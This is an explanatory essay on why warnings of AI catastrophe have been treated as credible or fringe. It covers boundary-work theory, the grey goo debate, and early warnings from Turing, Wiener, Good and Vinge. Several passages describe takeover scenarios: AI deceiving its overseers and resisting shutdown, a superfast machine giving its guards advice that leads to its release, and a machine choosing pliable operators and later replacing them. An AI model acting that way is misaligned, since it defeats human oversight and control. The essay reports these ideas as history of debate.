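# How warnings of AI catastrophe have been judged credible or fringe

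## What makes a warning credible or fringe

Since the early 1950s, some scientists, philosophers and engineers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. For decades most AI researchers paid no attention. A minority began to study the danger from about 2014. Since 2023 the warning has reached parliaments and heads of government, where some people treat it as an emergency and others as science fiction or advertising for AI companies.

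Nearly identical warnings have been received very differently. At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, the reporter Peter Doocy read out a forecast that "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development stopped indefinitely, and the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Politicians of both American parties responded with alarm and calls for action, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

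The match isn't perfect. The 2023 forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian nonprofit. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes him more fully, as calling everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen" if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. Coxon wrote only "could". Doocy also drew some of the laughter by asking, deadpan, whether the end of all human life "does not sound good".

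Still, the press secretary answered the extinction forecast differently from a milder warning. Moments earlier, Doocy had asked about an open letter on AI's "profound risks to society", and Jean-Pierre gave an ordinary policy answer that cited the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She responded to the extinction forecast with a remark about Doocy's delivery. When he followed up with "It sounds crazy. But is it?", she went back to the blueprint and never addressed whether the forecast might be right.

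### Credibility, fringe status and truth

Credibility is the degree to which a particular audience believes a claim or trusts a speaker. In *Cordelia's Love*, Shapin (1995) surveyed two decades of research by historians and sociologists on how scientific claims come to be believed. The title refers to *King Lear*, in which Cordelia tells her father the plain truth and loses her share of the kingdom, while her two sisters flatter him and gain it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarized Shapin's point as "Validity does not equal credibility."

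A claim is fringe for an audience when its members think they may dismiss it without answering it. Making such a claim often also damages the reputation of the person who makes it. Disagreement alone doesn't make a claim fringe, since a physicist who writes a rebuttal is treating the claim as worth answering. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, roughly measures how fringe a theory is by the extent to which both proposals and criticisms of it are missing from its field's peer-reviewed journals.

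*Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) describes how physicists who study gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, ignored a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. When Collins asked them to justify this, they answered that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the author had accomplished little, and that attacks on relativity were outdated. None of these reasons addresses the paper's argument. Ignoring the paper may well have been sensible, though, because nobody can read everything and expertise includes knowing what to skip.

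Whether a claim is taken seriously is a separate question from whether it is true. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Geologists ridiculed the "drifters" who agreed with him through the first half of the century, then celebrated them after 1967 as early champions of plate tectonics. Gradowski argues that the stigma held back useful research, including work on predicting earthquakes and volcanic activity on a global scale. During that time, the false belief that continents stay in place was respectable. Belief in N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903, was also briefly respectable. Dozens of scientists reported seeing N-rays, and the French Academy of Sciences gave Blondlot a prize.

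The eventual acceptance of continental drift is not a reason to expect the same for other unpopular views, because a list of ridiculed ideas that were later accepted leaves out the ones that stayed wrong. Gradowski, who wants scientists to be far more tolerant of fringe theories, quotes a critic's remark from 1980 that nearly all earth scientists came to accept moving continents in under a decade, while no one had joined the fringe after 18 years of spacecraft studies of Venus.

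A claim's popularity with the public doesn't determine whether scientists find it credible. Films about robot uprisings were popular for decades while AI journals published almost nothing on the subject. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that this reach is no evidence that the claim is more credible than earlier warnings that drew less attention. Famous supporters aren't enough to make a claim credible either. Gradowski notes that the theory that no virus causes AIDS remains fringe even though Nobel laureates have backed it. A claim can also be credible without majority agreement. AI researchers surveyed about extinction give widely varying answers, and a researcher who puts the chance near zero may still think the question is worth debating.

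Gradowski also counts how many norms of science a theory breaks, which puts forecasts of AI catastrophe at a disadvantage. One norm is that a theory be grounded in controlled experiments. Researchers can test whether a particular AI system deceives its users, but they can't run an experiment to test whether AI would end humanity. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of the academic literature, conclude that people can judge such futures more or less plausible but can't prove or disprove them. Another norm is that the proposer have training in the field. Yudkowsky had none, while Coxon's job was training large AI models. This difference between the 2023 and 2026 warnings is in who gave them, and it doesn't change the argument.

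### Possibility, probability and priority

A warning that AI could kill everyone may contain up to three claims. The possibility claim is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The probability claim, which often includes a percentage and a date, is that the chance is substantial. The priority claim is that the danger deserves research, money or law now.

Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction can still argue that preventing it should be a priority. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction works out at 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any other danger a government deals with. This argument depends on the 1% being meaningful, which Bareis and colleagues doubt because they see no agreed way to estimate the probability of an event without precedent.

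A person can also accept the first claim and reject the third. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, accepted that killer robots might arrive in the far future, but compared working on the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Many critics who study the present harms of AI reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that the money and attention spent on runaway machines would do more good if spent on problems such as the use of AI tools to police vulnerable groups. Some go further and call the possibility claim unfounded.

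An audience can take up part of a warning, as American senators did in September 2026. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted him as saying that the bill he was preparing with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune would cover "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Coxon, however, had warned of a race to build self-improving machines. Biological and nuclear weapons are an older worry that legislators already know how to write laws about. By 29 September the talks on the bill had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That does not necessarily mean the senators had rejected the priority claim, since people who all want a law can still fail to agree on its text.

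### Researchers, journalists and policymakers

A warning's credibility depends on the audience, so it can rise with one audience while staying the same with another. The signs of credibility also differ by audience.

Among researchers, publication is the easiest sign of credibility to count. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large indexes of academic literature for articles on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 results, and 81 papers remained after they removed duplicates and articles that didn't fit. This shows that the topic does get published, though 81 papers is a tiny number for a subject as busy as AI. The figure also undercounts the wider research, because AI researchers publish heavily at conferences and on preprint servers, and an engineer who studies why a system resists being switched off may never use the words "existential risk".

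Funding is a second sign of credibility, though a slower one. Collins and colleagues observe that funders and policymakers follow the scientific mainstream, and mostly think they should. If so, a grant from a national science agency is better evidence of a subject's standing than the same sum from a billionaire worried about the subject.

Harm to careers is the hardest sign to see because much of it consists of papers that nobody wrote, though memoirs sometimes offer a glimpse. In the early 1950s the mapmaker Marie Tharp found evidence of a rift valley down the middle of the Atlantic. She later recalled that her colleague Bruce Heezen groaned that it could not be, because it looked too much like continental drift.

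In news coverage, the signs of a warning's standing include whom journalists quote and in what tone. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, whose full headline also mentioned a "Robot Apocalypse", shows the comic tone of 2023. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) covered the subject as a politics story and quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". The tone had changed more than the vocabulary, since the headline still used loaded words like "panic" and "doomsday". Another sign is whether reporters discuss the claim or the motive behind it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly backed Coxon, many people took the post for a blunder or for "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market listing.

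Policymakers' speeches, hearings, official reports, bills and laws can all show whether they find a warning credible, but some show this better than others. A speech is easy to give, and in the US Congress a single member can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. Three years later, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that American lawmakers had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The speech and the bill show that a politician could now say such things without ridicule. An enacted law, with funding and penalties, would be much stronger evidence that policymakers found the warnings credible.

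Policymakers can also lag far behind researchers. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders still complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the risk (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*). Policymakers disagree with one another too. In the week that members of Congress demanded action over Coxon's warning, reporters asked President Donald Trump about concerns that AI might lead to human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," and added that the real worry was losing the AI race to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

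### The basic vocabulary

An *AI catastrophe* is an event in which AI systems, or people using them, kill a large share of humanity or permanently remove human control. It could happen if people used AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, or if an autonomous system deceived its overseers and resisted shutdown. Many researchers worry most about AI improving AI faster than anyone can follow.

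An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed half the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that no human can beat isn't superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

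*P(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. These figures are hard to compare because they can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's "more than 10%" refers to the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Sources can also describe the same person's estimate differently. Axios reports the 10% to 20% estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, as the probability of human extinction, while Lichtenberg reports it as the probability of "AI-driven catastrophe".

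Two research fields focus on the harms of AI. *AI safety* studies how to keep AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious harm. *AI ethics* studies present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. Both fields could study a biased medical system, but their researchers have often competed for attention and money.

### Changes in status, 1951 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
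| 1951 | Alan Turing says in a lecture that humans should expect machines to take control at some stage |
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns in *Science* that people may be unable to stop a fast machine in time |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines |
| 2000 | *Wired* prints the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that robots and other new technologies could end humanity |
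| 2009 | A panel of leading AI researchers reports overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and loss of control |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issue public warnings |
| 2015 | Musk gives $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial |
| 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
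| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI; the White House briefing room laughs at an extinction forecast |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies sign the statement on extinction risk |
| September 2023 | Von der Leyen repeats the extinction warning to the European Parliament |
| November 2023 | At a British summit, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
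| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development |
| September 2026 | Members of both parties in Congress call for new rules after Coxon's resignation; Senate talks on a bipartisan bill stall |

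## Boundary-work: how scientists decide what counts as science

A researcher can reject a warning by arguing that it is false, or by saying that it isn't science without addressing whether it is true. Sociologists use the term boundary-work for drawing the limits of science in this second way, and they have studied it in disputes much older than the one over AI.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) started from philosophers' long failure to find a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Auguste Comte proposed reasoning combined with observation. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be wrong. But other activities repeatedly turned out to share the proposed feature, or working scientists turned out to lack it.

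People separate science from non-science every day without help from philosophers. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, funds research by some physicists but none by psychics. Money, jobs and public trust depend on such decisions, so Gieryn proposed to study how people make them and what they gain.

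He defined boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. The characteristics can concern science's practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organization. Science has many features, some of which conflict, so a speaker can select the ones that exclude a particular rival.

### Gieryn's three cases

John Tyndall, a lecturer at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public money and more places in schools for Victorian science. Religion was an obstacle because the churches had power over education and the authorities called national days of prayer against a cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. Tyndall backed a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. In his lectures he contrasted religion with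 science, which he described as useful, factual and free of emotion.

Engineers were a different obstacle, because many Britons believed that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to scientists. Tyndall responded by describing science as theoretical and pure. He said in 1876 that brewers had learned the conditions of success but not the reasons for it, so they couldn't explain why a batch went sour. When people demanded practical results from science, he asked what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had.

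Tyndall therefore presented science as useful when he was arguing with the clergy and as above mere usefulness when he was arguing with engineers. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side helped. This didn't always work. As an adviser on lighthouses, he lost to the engineers and resigned in 1882. British public spending on civil research reached £2 million by 1914, two decades after his death, but it is hard to know how much his lectures contributed.

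Gieryn's next case is phrenology, the theory that the brain consists of separate organs for separate mental faculties and that bumps on the skull reveal the organs' sizes. George Combe promoted it as a science in early 19th-century Edinburgh, against opposition from the city's anatomists. Part of the dispute was over testable claims. Combe held that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men, but the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found it larger in women. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, so Hamilton's exact measurements were irrelevant.

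The two men also argued about who was entitled to judge. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and he compared himself to Galileo. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get either the chair of logic at Edinburgh University or a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Scientists later took some ideas of phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, into physiological psychology, but they still excluded Combe.

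Gieryn's last case was recent when he wrote. In August 1982, the US Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an engineering meeting that Soviet scientists attended. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported on whether open research was helping the Soviet military. The panel argued that university research produces basic knowledge, not instructions for building hardware. It blamed the leaks on equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and concluded that the government should leave university research alone. Although the panel treated basic research as remote from technology when discussing secrecy, in the same report it credited that research with America's technological lead and hinted that federal funding was too low.

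Gieryn concludes that scientists do boundary-work for three purposes. The first is to expand their authority into territory that another profession claims, as Tyndall did. The second is to monopolize authority by excluding rivals who also claim to be scientists, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". The third is to protect their autonomy by blaming people outside science for bad consequences. This third purpose matters most for warnings of catastrophe, because such a warning is a claim about the consequences of research. Scientists can answer that only misuse by others would be dangerous, or that the danger exists only in novels.

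### Credibility contests

The 1983 article concentrates on what scientists say about science, while Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), gives more attention to their audience. He argued that science gets its authority "downstream" of the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people who can't repeat an experiment still have to decide whom to believe. They rely on rough mental maps that put some claims inside science and others in pseudoscience, ideology or faith.

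When rival parties each claim the authority of science in presenting their accounts to an audience, the dispute is a credibility contest. Gieryn's examples include two chemists' 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature (cold fusion) and debates in the US Congress over whether the social sciences belong with the natural sciences. He found that centuries of these disputes had produced no stable criteria for separating science from everything else, and that a boundary accepted in one contest may be rejected in the next.

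### Demarcation, refutation and science advice

Popper wanted to know where the line around science ought to be. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1983 that this was a "pseudo-problem", partly because Popper's rule counts as scientific any crank claim definite enough to be proved false. He advised dropping the label and asking how good the evidence is. Gieryn offered no criterion either, but he thought the label was worth studying because people gain and lose so much by it.

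Boundary-work also differs from refutation. A refutation gives a reason to think a claim false, and the reason is equally good whoever offers it. Boundary-work gives a reason to think that the claim or the speaker doesn't belong. Hamilton's experiments on the cerebellum were an attempt at refutation, while his demand for an anatomist's endorsement was boundary-work. An endorsement wouldn't have changed the facts about the cerebellum, but the demand wasn't necessarily unreasonable, because a speaker's training can be good evidence of reliability, depending on what kind of expertise the question calls for.

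Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied scientific advice to American regulators, where the dispute is over the line between science and policy. Toxicologists can estimate how many cancers a chemical will cause, for example, but somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. Agencies and their advisers often decide together which questions count as scientific, because both benefit when the public accepts the advice. Gieryn's cases are more adversarial and closer to what happens when researchers dismiss a warning.

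### The symmetry objection

An obvious objection to Gieryn's method is that it doesn't show who was right. Sociologists who use it ask what anatomists and phrenologists each claimed about science and what each stood to gain. They treat the two sides alike deliberately, and call this symmetry. But bumps on the skull don't reveal character, which may be a large part of why phrenology lost, and an account that leaves this out could miss the main cause. It could also give cranks an excuse, since anyone whose theory is rejected can say that scientists are only protecting their own authority.

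Defenders of symmetry reply that people at the time were still trying to find out the truth, so it can't explain how they made up their minds. A claim's truth also doesn't reliably predict how scientists first receive it, since they mocked continental drift, which was right, and awarded a prize for N-rays, which don't exist. Historians therefore have to look for what persuaded people at the time. That can include experiments, such as Hamilton's, which Gieryn does report.

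This reply is good enough for a history of credibility. It doesn't help someone defending a rejected theory, because a scientist's interest in excluding a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. The anatomists had reputations to protect whether or not Hamilton had measured correctly, and finding out whether he had requires looking at the measurements.

### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is a useful test of the concept, because its best-known popularizer also warned that it could end life on Earth. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by positioning atoms and molecules precisely. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, recalls that Drexler expected assemblers to bring the colonization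 of the solar system and something close to immortality. Drexler also wrote that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats" to life. Self-copying assemblers that got out of control could consume the planet's resources and leave only a mass of machines, which he called grey goo.

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the history of nanotechnology through 16 interviews, 12 congressional hearings and hundreds of news items. They found that few scientists had heard of nanotechnology in the late 1980s, and that those few considered it science fiction. According to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, many dismissed Drexler's tiny robots as "so self-evidently absurd as not to be worth considering".

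The word "nanotechnology" gained much wider acceptance than the idea. By 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory was using it for making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size, with no mention of assemblers. Physicists and chemists adopted it during the 1990s. The most prominent of them was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a form of carbon. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had sparked his interest in the field. He gave keynote talks in 1995 and 1997 at conferences of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote and prepare for nanotechnology.

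Then researchers saw a chance to get large sums of money. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that biomedical budgets were doubling in the late 1990s while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research program, in a speech that invoked arranging atoms one by one. One physicist admitted in an interview that researchers seeking this money had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler".

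In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about both grey goo and intelligent robots in an essay in *Wired*. According to Baum, Smalley believed that such speculation threatened public support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which is Drexler's own organization and so not a neutral source, goes further and says that Smalley set out to dismiss the danger because he feared for government funding. But Smalley did say that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology, and that the federal initiative should go forward.

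### The technical argument

Smalley published his case against assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that each atom's final position in a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms near it, so full control would take many mechanical fingers working at once in a space about a nanometre wide. The fingers would be too fat to fit, because they are made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger carrying it and the machine couldn't release it in the right place.

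Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal that year, and he continued the argument in open letters in 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would hold whole molecules and bring them together in the right position, while the atoms inside each molecule stayed bonded to their neighbours. He pointed to the ribosome, which already builds proteins precisely in living cells without fingers.

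In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed an exchange of four letters between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley accepted Drexler's example of the ribosome, but argued that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry the assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that they would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, he wrote, and control over position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

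By then the disagreement had narrowed to how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone. Experiments might settle that, but letters couldn't. Both men's arguments had gaps. Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water, since some work in other liquids. Drexler had referred him to the book *Nanosystems* (1992), but a later critic, Steven Edwards, pointed out that it contains no blueprint for an assembler. It describes a manipulator arm of four million atoms without specifying which atoms or how to put them together.

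### The boundary-work in the same letters

Much of the correspondence had nothing to do with molecules. Smalley wrote that he had led Drexler into a room "to talk about real chemistry" and that Drexler had walked out, back into a "mechanical world". He then described essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he called on other chemists to help in "turning on the light". Whether children were frightened has no bearing on whether an assembler could work, but the passage placed Drexler outside chemistry and treated his ideas as children's stories.

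Drexler did boundary-work as well. He cited 20 years of technical publications, a doctorate from MIT and the physicist Richard Feynman, who in a 1959 lecture had imagined factories building ever smaller factories. He also wrote that Smalley's questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering", which would make Smalley, a chemist, the wrong judge. Drexler's allies also drew boundaries. The Foresight Institute labelled the version in science fiction novels "nanotek", and in 1998 its co-founder Christine Peterson complained about "wannabes looking for funding" who had taken over the word nanotechnology.

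Boundary-work can accompany good arguments as well as bad ones. The essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* calls it silly to dismiss Drexler's machines as pseudoscience on the grounds that nobody has ever seen one, but accepts that a critic could fairly attack their feasibility from known physics. Smalley made that kind of attack when he asked about chemistry without water.

Smalley's detailed objection can't explain why scientists first dismissed Drexler's idea as fiction, because they had done so more than a decade before he published it. During the 1990s they still mixed with the futurists at conferences, and in 1998 the National Science Foundation co-sponsored a forum alongside a Foresight meeting. Open hostility came after the funding and Joy's essay. The most likely explanation is that most scientists had always thought Drexler wrong, and that by 2001 they had a strong reason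 to say so in public. The order of events can be checked for AI too, by asking whether researchers dismissed the danger before or after someone published an argument against it.

The exclusion worked, at least in Washington. After 2003, when a new law put federal nanotechnology research on a firmer footing, futurists stopped appearing at the congressional hearings that Granqvist and Laurila examined. But the scientists didn't fully control the boundary, because the popular word they had borrowed kept its associations. An article defending Drexler in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that legislators thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, not "stain-free nano-pants". If so, the physical sciences profited from a vision that their leading spokesman called impossible.

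Editors also had a part in this. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied the 2003 exchange and the magazines around it, which they call "para-scientific" media: publications with close ties to scientific journals that also address other readers. They argue that while the two men used *Chemical & Engineering News* as a platform, people in these media also recruited them to reduce many uncertainties to two opposed views, which drew readers and influenced policy and research agendas. A for-and-against format left little room for the view that assemblers were possible but grey goo very unlikely.

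British scientists assessed grey goo less dramatically, through a workshop and a report. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) described the workshop, which it had held with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, while some experts worried about the health effects of nanotubes and other tiny particles. The academies' full report in July 2004 responded to the grey goo warning, which many scientists had not done in the 1980s. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and concentrated on the particles.

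A month earlier, Drexler had largely withdrawn the warning himself. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, because other designs are simpler and more efficient. The announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still described runaway replicators as "theoretically possible". Drexler no longer claimed they were likely, because he thought nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering. Smalley had disputed that they were possible at all, so Drexler's change of position didn't concede Smalley's argument. Drexler later complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that fear of runaway machines had drawn attention away from more serious issues, including strategic competition over the technology.

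## How AI researchers kept catastrophe outside their field, 1951 to 2013

Scientists dismissed grey goo for more than a decade before Smalley published a detailed objection to it, but a published objection to warnings about AI came early. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might lose control of learning machines, and an IBM researcher disputed this in the same journal four months later. Researchers mostly didn't respond to later warnings until 2008, when a panel of leading AI researchers took up the subject.

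### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, discussed machine takeover in a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He argued that if intelligent machines were possible, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In another talk that year, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

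Turing's best-known opponents attacked the idea that machines could think. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, had argued in 1949 that the idea suited political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious belief. Turing's joking manner also made his remarks about machines taking over easy to ignore, and scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant them. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in 2004, called the remarks "comic-strip stuff".

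Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. At the start of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games and could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play.

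He then gave two reasons why such machines could be dangerous. First, they could work so fast that people might understand what they were doing only after they had finished. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Second, a machine pursues the goal its makers specify, which may not be the goal they want. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that learned from war games with badly chosen rules for victory might sacrifice the nation to win on points.

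None of this required a machine more intelligent than people. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead in some respects for a long time.

### Samuel's refutation

The checkers program belonged to Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours. He nevertheless rejected the conclusion that Wiener drew from it. The passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his reasoning:

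1. A machine is not a genie. It doesn't work by magic and has no will.
2. Nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.
3. A machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them under the programmer's rules.
4. A machine can do nothing of this kind until someone has told it how to proceed.

Anyone who disagreed, Samuel concluded, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

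The first premise is true of the machines of 1960, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having a will. The genies and talismans in his examples carry out orders too literally. The second premise is true if "put in" covers every consequence of a program, including those its author never foresaw, but then it offers no reassurance. If it means that the programmer knows what will come out, Samuel's own checkers program is a counterexample.

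The third premise comes closest to a real disagreement, but accepting it means accepting much of the opposing case. The owner of the bottle factory did want bottles, and the machine went wrong by following that intention further than he would have. The fourth has the same weakness, because a programmer can tell a machine how to learn without knowing what it will learn, and none of the four premises addresses speed.

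Still, Samuel treated the warning as something to refute, and *Science* printed both articles. In 1960, then, Wiener's warning was disputed but not fringe.

Two decades later, Samuel was more dismissive. In draft comments for a mathematician who had asked him to review an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He added that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Twenty years of useful computers was evidence against an imminent disaster, but it couldn't show what would happen with the much more capable machines that Samuel himself expected.

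Journalists had meanwhile linked the subject to folklore. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) introduced it with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines.

### Good, Vinge and Joy

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, supplied the argument behind most later warnings. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

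Writers who quote this passage often leave out the proviso, according to Gizmodo. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1965 Good recommended building the machine as well as warning about it.

His argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be, so progress could level off if every gain were harder to achieve than the last. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he bet that it didn't and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. He also remarked that the cliché about computers doing only what people program them to do, which was close to Samuel's second premise, had "begun to wear thin". But he published the essay in an anthology of what he called "partly-baked ideas", which few scientists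 would feel obliged to refute.

In 1970 Good became more worried. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit devoted to AI risk, collected the key passages of Good's paper in a timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine soon was worth discussing because the consequences would be enormous. He proposed an association to consider the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He also doubted that people could just switch the machine off. It might recommend well-paid older men with no fear for their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. Apparently nobody cited the paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

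Good had complained in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. Its next prominent advocate, Vernor Vinge, wrote science fiction and taught mathematics and computer science. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within 30 years and end the human era. He argued that locking up such a machine wouldn't work, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that led to its release.

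Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems was a computing insider. Besides grey goo, he warned in his 2000 essay that intelligent robots able to copy themselves might displace humanity, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology, replied that Joy had left out society, since protest and regulation change a technology's course long before it matures. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real but objected that abandoning whole fields would require a totalitarian government and drive the work underground. These replies disputed Joy's forecast and remedy but did not address Wiener's problem of specifying the right goal.

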